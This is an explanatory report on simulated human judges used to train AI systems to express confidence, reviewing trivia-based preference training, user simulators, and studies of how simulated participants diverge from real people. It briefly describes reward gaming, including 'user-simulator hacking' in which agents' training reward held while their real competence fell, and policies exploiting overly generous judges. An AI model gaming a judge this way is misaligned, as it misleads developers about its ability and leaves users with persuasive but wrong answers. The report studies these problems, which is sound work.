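# How far simulated human judges can be trusted to train AI systems in expressing confidence

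## What is a simulated human judge, and how does it become a training signal?

A simulated human judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose output replaces a person's response or verdict. Developers increasingly use language models to train and test other models. They prompt a second model to respond as a person would and use its output as the score, instead of asking people whether an answer is convincing or a conversation useful. Expressions of confidence are hard to judge this way because people often decide whether to use an AI's answer before they can check it, and the wording can sway that decision.

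When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise", Mistral-7B, a small open model, names *I'm Your Woman* without expressing any doubt. The correct answer is *Dangerous Minds*. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built a training method to discourage such answers. They gave the model 10,000 trivia questions and collected ten responses to each. Software then blanked out the answer in each response, leaving only the phrasing around it, and passed the rest to a second model. The second model's prompt began "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and asked whether it would accept the answer based only on how it sounded. The researchers took the probability of a "yes" and counted anything above 0.66, the median in their data, as acceptance.

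The training signal also depended on an answer key. Correct answers that the second model accepted and incorrect answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Correct answers that it rejected came next, and incorrect answers that it accepted, called false accepts, came last. The researchers paired better-ranked with worse-ranked responses to the same question, almost 14,000 pairs in all, and adjusted the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to favour the better response in each pair. A confident sentence about the wrong film therefore ranks below a hesitant one. The model being trained is called the policy, and phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, but" are called confidence markers.

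The second model, rather than a person, judged all of these training responses. It was prompted to accept answers that sound confident and reject the rest. That rule is a reasonable guess about how human listeners react, but it needs to be checked against real people.

### Four kinds of simulated judge

The second model in the trivia example is a simulated listener. Developers also use three other kinds of simulated judge, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and the human data they are based on.

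| Kind | Input | Output | Human data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated listener | One question and one answer, or part of an answer | Accept or reject, or a probability of accepting | Often none beyond the language model's general training |
| User simulator | A goal and the conversation so far | The user's next message, sometimes with a rating | None specific to the task if it only follows a role-playing prompt; real conversation logs if developers fine-tune it |
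| Reward model | A prompt and a complete response | One number | People's choices between competing responses |
| LLM grader | A response or whole conversation, usually with scoring instructions | A score or a preference | Often none beyond the language model's general training |

Even within one row, two designs with the same name require rather different judgements. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave simulated listeners a question, a label stating the AI agent's specialty and only the opening of its answer, which included a confidence marker. The listener then had to choose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up. In the trivia method, the listener receives the whole response with the answer removed.

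User simulators write the user's side of a conversation and evaluate the AI system at the end. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate jobs. A simulator can resemble people in one and differ from them in the other. Most developers prompt a general model to play a user. The alternative is to fine-tune a model, continuing its training on what real users typed.

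A simulator trained on messages written by people may still be trained on ratings generated by another model. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulators on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, to produce both the next user message and a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. People wrote the messages, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the ratings by reading the logs and inferring, for more than 238,000 turns, what the user had probably thought of the previous reply.

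### From verdict to changed weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on those choices to give each response a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that 73 per cent of people would choose it. The policy, which is the model being trained, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

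Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The procedure is the same whether a person or a simulated judge ranked the pair, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could use it with a simulated listener.

Reinforcement learning against a user simulator extends the scheme to whole conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), only the simulator receives the goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The simulator and the assistant exchange up to five messages each. Two LLM graders, which receive both the goal and the conversation, each give a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. Training then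 makes the assistant's replies in better-scoring conversations more probable, and the cycle repeats. Naous and colleagues use the simulator's own ratings as the reward instead, and removing the external grader cut the computation for a training run by more than half.

These methods differ in how easily the policy can exploit a faulty judge. In the trivia method, the listener judged the starting model's responses once, and the model then trained on that fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new output throughout training, so wording that earns an undeserved high score becomes more frequent in the next round, whether or not any person would have liked it.

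### Why developers use simulators

The obvious reason to simulate human judges is cost. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later paid human annotators $1.66 per batch of 20 answers, or about $15 an hour, to test their method. Their training procedure needed verdicts on some 100,000 responses. At the same rate, one human verdict on each would have cost about $8,300 and, at seven to ten minutes a batch, taken roughly 580 to 830 hours. That is affordable for a single experiment, but much less so for reinforcement learning, where the responses change with every update and the old verdicts go out of date.

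The same arithmetic implies that simulated judges save time, because a training run would have to pause while people answered. Suh and colleagues also argue that simulators are safer, because they spare people from conversations with half-trained models. The financial savings, however, are hard to measure. Wang and Hu wanted to compare the cost of their simulated listeners with that of the human study they were replicating, but the study's published record gives only a minimum hourly wage, not the total time or total spending.

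### Trust and reliance

A simulator has to reproduce a particular human response, such as trust or reliance, which are easy to confuse. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which in this context means acting on an AI's answer instead of checking it or deciding alone. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance.

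Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. The two are only loosely related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between stated trust in an AI system and agreement with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. The correlation turned negative when the analysis split participants by the kind of explanation they had seen. One reason for the loose relationship may be that people sometimes rely on AI because they have no alternative. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI answers but used them heavily, and one explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

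Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that the trust people report in an AI assistant can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, this group still adopted its answer 61 per cent of the time. That is clearly above the roughly 40 per cent who the researchers estimated would have switched by chance, given that each participant felt unsure about the last question. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, the group gave it 2.5 on a seven-point scale. A simulator that predicts the questionnaire answers correctly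 could therefore mispredict the behaviour, and vice versa.

Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies look only at whether the final decision was right. Another ten also ask what the person would have decided alone, and count how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice or keep a right answer despite wrong advice. This stricter measure distinguishes good judgement from mere agreement, but it can't be applied to a listener instructed to know nothing, because that listener has no answer of its own to keep or give up.

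### Calibration, with a worked example

Calibration is how closely a speaker's confidence matches how often their answers are correct. A well-calibrated speaker gets 70 per cent of answers right when they express 70 per cent confidence. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as a weighted average gap. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin is weighted by the bin's share of the answers. An ECE of zero is a perfect score.

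AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and this separation, and lower is better.

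Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence on ten of them and gets seven right, and it states 60 per cent on the other ten and gets three right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.3. Each group contains half the questions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
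| The same answers at 65% and 35% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| The same answers, all at 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Subtracting 25 points from every stated confidence removes most of the calibration error but does not change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, stating 50 per cent for all of them gives perfect calibration but doesn't help a reader decide which to believe. In a simulation with weak separation (an AUROC of 0.71), *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calculates that a model that cuts its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers must also withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones.

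Two departures from standard usage affect how to read the experiments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues apply ECE and AUROC to the listener's probability of accepting an answer, so their figures describe how confident the answer makes the listener rather than the confidence the speaker states. They also weight all bins equally and call a higher AUROC better calibration, though "better separation" would be more exact. Zhou and colleagues use the ECE formula to measure the simulator's fidelity. They group tasks by difficulty and compare the AI system's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with real ones.

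### Three separate questions

Whether a simulated judge is good enough for training depends on three things that studies often run together.

A simulated judge can match people's responses to existing outputs in order, level or size of effect, which Wang and Hu score separately. Suppose people accept confidently worded answers 80 per cent of the time and hedged ones 40 per cent, while a simulator accepts them 99 and 95 per cent of the time. The simulator correctly ranks confident wording as more persuasive, but it overstates acceptance of both kinds of answer and shrinks a 40-point effect to four points. The order may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two phrasings to test on people, but training that must determine how much hedging is enough also needs the size of the effect.

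Agreement with people on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a simulated judge will still match them on answers optimised to score well with it, because training moves the policy towards the answers the judge scores most generously. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking" in agents trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. The agents' training reward held up while their real competence at the task declined. The transfer gap is the difference between a policy's performance with simulated judges and its performance with people, and only a test on people measures it directly.

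Human responses may be a poor training target, because a perfect simulator also reproduces human error. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers from participants, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent. If a perfect copy of these participants were the judge, a policy rewarded only for acceptance would have no incentive to be right. Reward models have a related problem wherever the people who supplied the preference data marked down expressions of doubt. The trivia method avoids rewarding persuasion as such because it checks every verdict against an answer key, but many of the questions people ask AI systems have no answer key.

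## Where do simulated participants match real people, and where do they diverge?

Most of the evidence on how well language models imitate people comes from social science. Researchers give a model a survey or experiment that people have already taken, usually with a persona (a description of the person it should play), and compare the answers. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported that a language model could reproduce how demographic groups in the United States had answered political surveys, and introduced the term "silicon samples" for these simulated respondents. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from the self-reports of about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents matched those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

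Many researchers adopted the method without checking it closely. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. In 35 of them, the only check was whether the simulation matched the average human answer to each question. Eleven also looked at how widely the answers varied, and six compared the simulation with individual people. A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail the next, so a general verdict on whether language models "can simulate people" is little help to someone building a simulated judge.

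### The direction and size of effects

Simulated participants match real people best in experiments that measure a treatment effect: the difference in average response between people who received, say, a persuasive message and people who did not. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as members of the public under each condition and subtracted one simulated average from the other. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of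 0.85. Memorisation alone can't explain the match, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted when the model's training data ended.

Asking a model to forecast a study's results can work as well as asking it to play the participants. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perception. Its forecasts correlated 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

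These correlations measure whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, not whether the predictions are the right size. A model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study for a general audience, puts the error at about a factor of two. A simulated listener with this fault would rank two phrasings correctly but mislead a developer about how much hedging is enough.

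Accuracy also drops outside simple survey experiments. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a broadly sympathetic review, notes that the working-paper version of their study found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments, with the least accurate predictions on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The two findings are compatible, since a model can often predict the right outcome but still rank effects poorly by size.

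Interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, are even harder to reproduce. For example, a hedge might put off novices but reassure experts. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found the same pattern in an experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, a task similar to a simulated listener's. Several effects had the same direction as in the human data, but their size and the factors that strengthened or weakened them varied from model to model.

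Simulated participants can give realistic answers even when they predict the effects of an intervention poorly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. Three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated a response for every participant. Their predictions of individual answers missed by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for regressions fitted to the human data. Their predictions of the interventions' effects missed by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10), so a developer with no experimental data could not have used the realism of the answers to judge the predicted effects.

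Choosing a prompt for realism can make the estimated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that brought simulated answers closest to those of real people who had received no intervention. That prompt increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which asked the model to reason through a psychological theory, reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but a developer who chose prompts for realism would not reliably have picked it.

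The worst errors were about behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change barely predicted how much they did about it (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. Li and Ji infer that the models partly derive behaviour from attitudes. A simulated judge built the same way may tie reliance (a behaviour) to trust (an attitude) much more closely than people do.

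Real participants also get tired and take shortcuts, so a simulator that does neither can make a product look better than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o, and then people, edit article summaries for a given audience while an algorithm tried to learn their preferences. In the simulation, both algorithms being tested beat a version that learned nothing after just one edit. With people, only one algorithm improved over time, and the researchers hesitated to call it better because its users had mostly just deleted sentences. For summaries aimed at children, the simulated editors' versions averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for the human versions. The study was small, with 30 people across three groups.

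### Average answers

Simulated participants match people best on the average answer to a familiar question. In data from 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between human and simulated averages across 133 questions. The polling company Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in simulations doing poorly, but some of its results also show close agreement. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the simulated results in its first test were within four percentage points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions.

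Simulated participants match real people less well on less familiar questions. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulated sample was asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. It put the wrong side in the lead and overstated support for both sides. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions with actual votes instead of another survey. Across 14 Senate races in November 2026, the typical error in the predicted margin was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic data did worse, but not absurdly so, since ordinary polls also missed by a good deal.

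*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest measure of how far simulated averages are from human ones. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the simulated average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how much answers vary). The researchers point out that an average from about ten randomly chosen people would be roughly as accurate. A developer who wants to know how the public reacts to one sentence can cheaply ask ten people, but the case for simulation is stronger when there are 100,000 sentences to test.

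### The spread of answers

Suppose ten people rate how convincing an answer is, from 1 to 7, and a simulator produces ten ratings of the same answer.

| | Ratings, in order | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratings of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 4 | 2.14 | 4 of 10 |
| Simulator | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 1 of 10 |

Comparing the mean ratings reveals no error. But if people act on an answer only when they rate it 5 or higher, four people will act on this answer, while the simulator predicts that only one person will. If the answer is wrong, the simulator has missed three of the four people the answer would mislead.

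The Wasserstein distance detects the difference. It measures how far, on average, the ratings in one set must move to turn it into the other, so identical distributions have a distance of zero. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between ratings when both lists are sorted and paired in order. The gaps here are 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2, so the distance is 1.6 points on the seven-point scale.

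The same distance can come from a mean mismatch, where the simulated answers are too high or too low overall, or from a dispersion mismatch, where they are too tightly clustered or too spread out. A variant of the measure averages the squared gaps, which gives 3.6 in the example. This is the sum of the squared difference between the means (0), the squared difference between the standard deviations (2.9) and a remainder due to shape (0.7), so the error in the example is mostly one of dispersion.

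Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, applied the distance to nine experiments from operations management, which studies how firms run inventories, queues and supply chains. The human data came from a large project in which several research groups repeated each experiment. In one experiment, participants who must order stock before they know the demand tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. The models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of the open models LLaMA and Qwen, largely reproduced the direction and statistical significance of such effects, but their distributions often looked quite different from the human ones, even for the stronger proprietary models. Dispersion mismatch accounted for an important part of the gap. The models also missed the extreme answers and the separate clusters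 that form when people follow different strategies.

Simulated answers vary less than human ones almost everywhere researchers have looked. Peng and colleagues found less variation in 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues compared standard deviations in four datasets, and in three of them the typical simulated standard deviation was 49 to 63 per cent of the human one. In the fourth, which contained Argyle and colleagues' predictions for a political survey, it was 99 per cent, which helps to explain the early optimism.

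In opinion surveys, simulated answers can vary too little, which makes the public seem to agree more than it does. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared synthetic surveys with its own high-quality polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal. Simulated samples can also leave out uncertain people. Almost none of Verasight's simulated respondents answered "Don't know" to the zoning question. A developer whose simulated listeners lacked such people would learn little about how an answer strikes someone who has not made up their mind.

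A narrow spread of simulated ratings around the right mean does no harm in training if the reward is the average rating. The missing extremes matter a great deal, however, if the reward counts acceptances or the aim is to protect the most credulous tenth of readers.

### Differences between groups

Smith and colleagues also found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. This can happen alongside the loss of spread, because the answers within each group cluster around an exaggerated version of that group's typical view. Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size, with 60 per cent support for a policy in one and 40 per cent in the other. A simulator that puts them at 95 and 5 per cent gets the national figure of 50 per cent right, but it widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 90 and removes most of the disagreement within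 each group.

Simulated participants can match national figures closely and still be far off for subgroups. In the Verasight test that came within four points overall, the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that error must be noise in the human sample, since small subgroups contain few real respondents. But sampling noise does not explain why the errors in Pew's work lean in a consistent direction.

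*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology use. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some questions, but erased real differences in people's reported access to services. Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Developers who add demographic personas to a simulated judge to better reflect the population may therefore make it less representative.

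Studies agree less about which groups are simulated least accurately. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues likewise found higher accuracy for participants with more education and income, and for political moderates. Pew's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. By contrast, Ashokkumar and colleagues found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. The studies measure different things, and a model could be wrong about what Republicans think on average but still predict fairly well how a message shifts their views. The evidence that accuracy differs by income and race is more consistent than the evidence about party.

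### Individual people

A digital twin is a language model that plays a particular person using extensive data about them. Peng and colleagues built twins from unusually good data. Each participant had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, and GPT-4.1 received all of these answers in its prompt. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part.

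The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
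| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The simulated twins were 75 per cent accurate, but random numbers would score 63 per cent. Giving the model all the personal data raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point compared with giving it none, and the gain over giving it only 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones did improve, so the twins became better at predicting who would answer higher than whom, but at 0.2 it was still weak.

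Peng and colleagues identify five distortions, three of which are insufficient individuation, stereotyping and representation bias. Insufficient individuation means that a twin's answers stay too close to the ones the model gives when it has no personal information. On average, the twins' answers differed from those default answers by 0.175 of the scale, and from the answers of the people they were meant to copy by 0.252. Stereotyping means that the twins rely too much on demographic facts and too little on the rest of the prompt. Representation bias means that the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others.

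Ideological bias is a consistent tilt in the content of the answers. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were also more favourable to technology, for instance more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. Any simulated judge of AI answers is worth checking for the same tilt, which could make it too ready to accept them. Hyper-rationality, the fifth distortion, means that the twins know too much and reason too well. They tended to display perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, and they did not reproduce the compromise effect, in which adding a more extreme option makes people favour the one now in the middle. A simulated listener that is supposed to be ignorant has the same problem, which is a good reason to hide the answer from it, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did in their trivia method.

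In a simpler test of personas, Ahn and colleagues predicted each participant's answer to every question with the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline uses no information about the individual, yet it beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. It has an advantage over a simulator because it uses human answers to the same question, and a simulation is unnecessary where those exist. The comparison still weakens the claim that such models imitate individuals, because much of their reported accuracy comes from predicting which questions get high or low answers from everybody.

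The researchers then subtracted each question's average from both the human and the simulated answers. The simulations explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the remaining variation in people's answers. No method could explain all of it, because people are inconsistent. In one dataset, participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variation was stable. The model explained 5.3 per cent of the variation in that dataset, or only about 9 per cent of the stable part.

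Most of the stable part was specific to the combination of person and question. Only 6.4 of the 61 percentage points came from some people generally giving higher answers than others. The rest came from particular likes and opinions, such as enjoying jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The model recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

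Whether a simulated judge needs to match individual people depends on the product. If a model is being trained to phrase its doubts well for the general public, the simulated readers need to match the population's average and spread, but they don't have to correspond to particular people. An assistant meant to adapt its tone to one user needs a judge that matches that user, and the evidence on individual matches is discouraging.

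### Why simulations diverge

There is some direct evidence of stereotyping by persona. Peng and colleagues found that fully informed twins answered more like twins given only demographic facts (a difference of 0.132 of the scale) than like either the bare model or the real person. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both prompts contain the same demographic facts, and a model should give similar answers to prompts that share information. Pew found exaggerated group differences, which also suggests stereotyping. But Ratto found that models sometimes compress those differences, so stereotyping can't be the only fault.

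Training data could distort simulations in two ways. First, a model may have been trained on reports of a classic experiment and repeat the published result. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a well-known version of the test but not in a new one. Memorization is a likely explanation, although the two tests also differed in other ways, and it does not explain Ashokkumar and colleagues' success on unpublished experiments. Second, the data may contain too little text by or about some groups. That would fit the lower accuracy for poorer and less educated people, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Ratto traced the errors to the training text.

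Many researchers suspect that some of the differences between simulated and real participants come from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests and give answers people approve of. A model trained to give the preferred response would plausibly lose some of the variety in the text it first learned from. Peng and colleagues list training on human feedback, the original data and the developer's standing instructions as possible sources of the ideological tilt, but do not separate their effects. Argyle and colleagues' predictions varied about as much as real people's answers, and this may point to instruction tuning because they used GPT-3, a model from before it became standard. But Ahn and colleagues' analysis of those predictions rests on a handful of political questions, so the topic could explain the result as well as the model does. A proper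 test would run the same studies on one model before and after instruction tuning.

Prompts and settings change the results, but no setting has proved reliable across tasks. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the models' distributions moved closer to the human ones in some experiments and further away in others. Adjusting how randomly the model picks its words helped more consistently, and sometimes let a small open model match a larger proprietary one. But randomness can widen the spread without making the simulated people more like real ones. Peng and colleagues got their best individual-level results with randomness set to zero.

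Most of these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, but newer models have not solved the problem so far. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro, the twins did no better overall. Ahn and colleagues confirmed that none of these models explained more of the individual differences.

Fine-tuning a model on human answers restores most of the spread. In the data from the 19 studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure. But it also cut the person-specific variation that the model explained from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, which means the model became worse at predicting who held which view. The average answers came no closer to the human ones.

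## How do real people respond when an AI sounds confident or unsure?

To check a simulated listener, a developer needs to know how people respond to the same wording. The most direct evidence comes from *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), whose human experiments Wang and Hu later repeated with language models. Participants played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying on a correct answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. If the gain and the loss are equal, a player should rely on the agent whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

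The researchers took their confidence markers from phrases that nine public models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, often produce, and sorted them into strong ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") and weak ("It could be"). For each of three experiments, they recruited 50 new participants from the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In one experiment, agents answered questions on five subjects. The table gives the percentage of replies that participants relied on.

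| Marker | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Moderate | 58.5 | 59.8 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Weak | 14.6 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Within each subject, wording changed how much people relied on the agent by 75 to 83 points, while the subject made a difference of about 10 points at most. People relied more on the agent in the two mathematical subjects, perhaps because they think computers are good at calculation.

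How much people rely on a phrase also depends on how confident the agent sounded in its earlier answers. In another experiment, participants saw two agents answer the same 30 geography questions. One mixed strong and moderate confidence markers, and the other mixed moderate and weak ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52 per cent of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57 per cent when they came from the unconfident one. (The paper's text gives 49 and 54 per cent, but the gap is the same.) Yet they rated the unconfident agent as less competent, and only 40 per cent wanted to work with it again, compared with 74 per cent for the confident one. A simulated listener that reads one answer at a time can't reproduce this effect because it has no earlier answers for comparison.

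In the third experiment, half of an agent's replies included greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" Participants found the agent much warmer with the greetings, but their reliance rose by only 1.7 points on average. The paper also reports that people rely 30 per cent more on models they see as more competent. That figure comes from comparing participants who had different impressions of the agent, so it doesn't show that making an agent seem more competent would increase reliance by that much.

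These rates are averages, so they don't show whether each participant accepts moderate wording some of the time or half of them always accept it and the other half never do.

### Doubt in a complete answer

Outside a game, people usually see the whole answer and can check it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resource they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the replies were wrong. One of these groups saw no expressions of doubt, while the other two saw doubt at the start of half of the replies. One group saw it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in impersonal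 form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The doubt was unrelated to whether the reply was right.

| Group | Final answer agrees with the AI | Final answer is correct | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

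First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. A direct comparison of the two groups found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system, so these results don't establish that first-person doubt is the stronger warning. Within each group, impersonal doubt had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to, cutting agreement from 84.7 to 70.9 per cent. First-person doubt cut it from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent, which was not significant.

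One explanation is that first-person doubt makes people doubt the system's other answers too. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, participants in the first-person group got 44 per cent of the questions right, compared with 33 per cent in the group that never saw doubt. The first-person group was also more likely than the impersonal group to attribute the doubt to the system's limitations (21 against 7 per cent). If this explanation is right, a simulated listener that judges each answer separately will miss part of the effect of first-person doubt.

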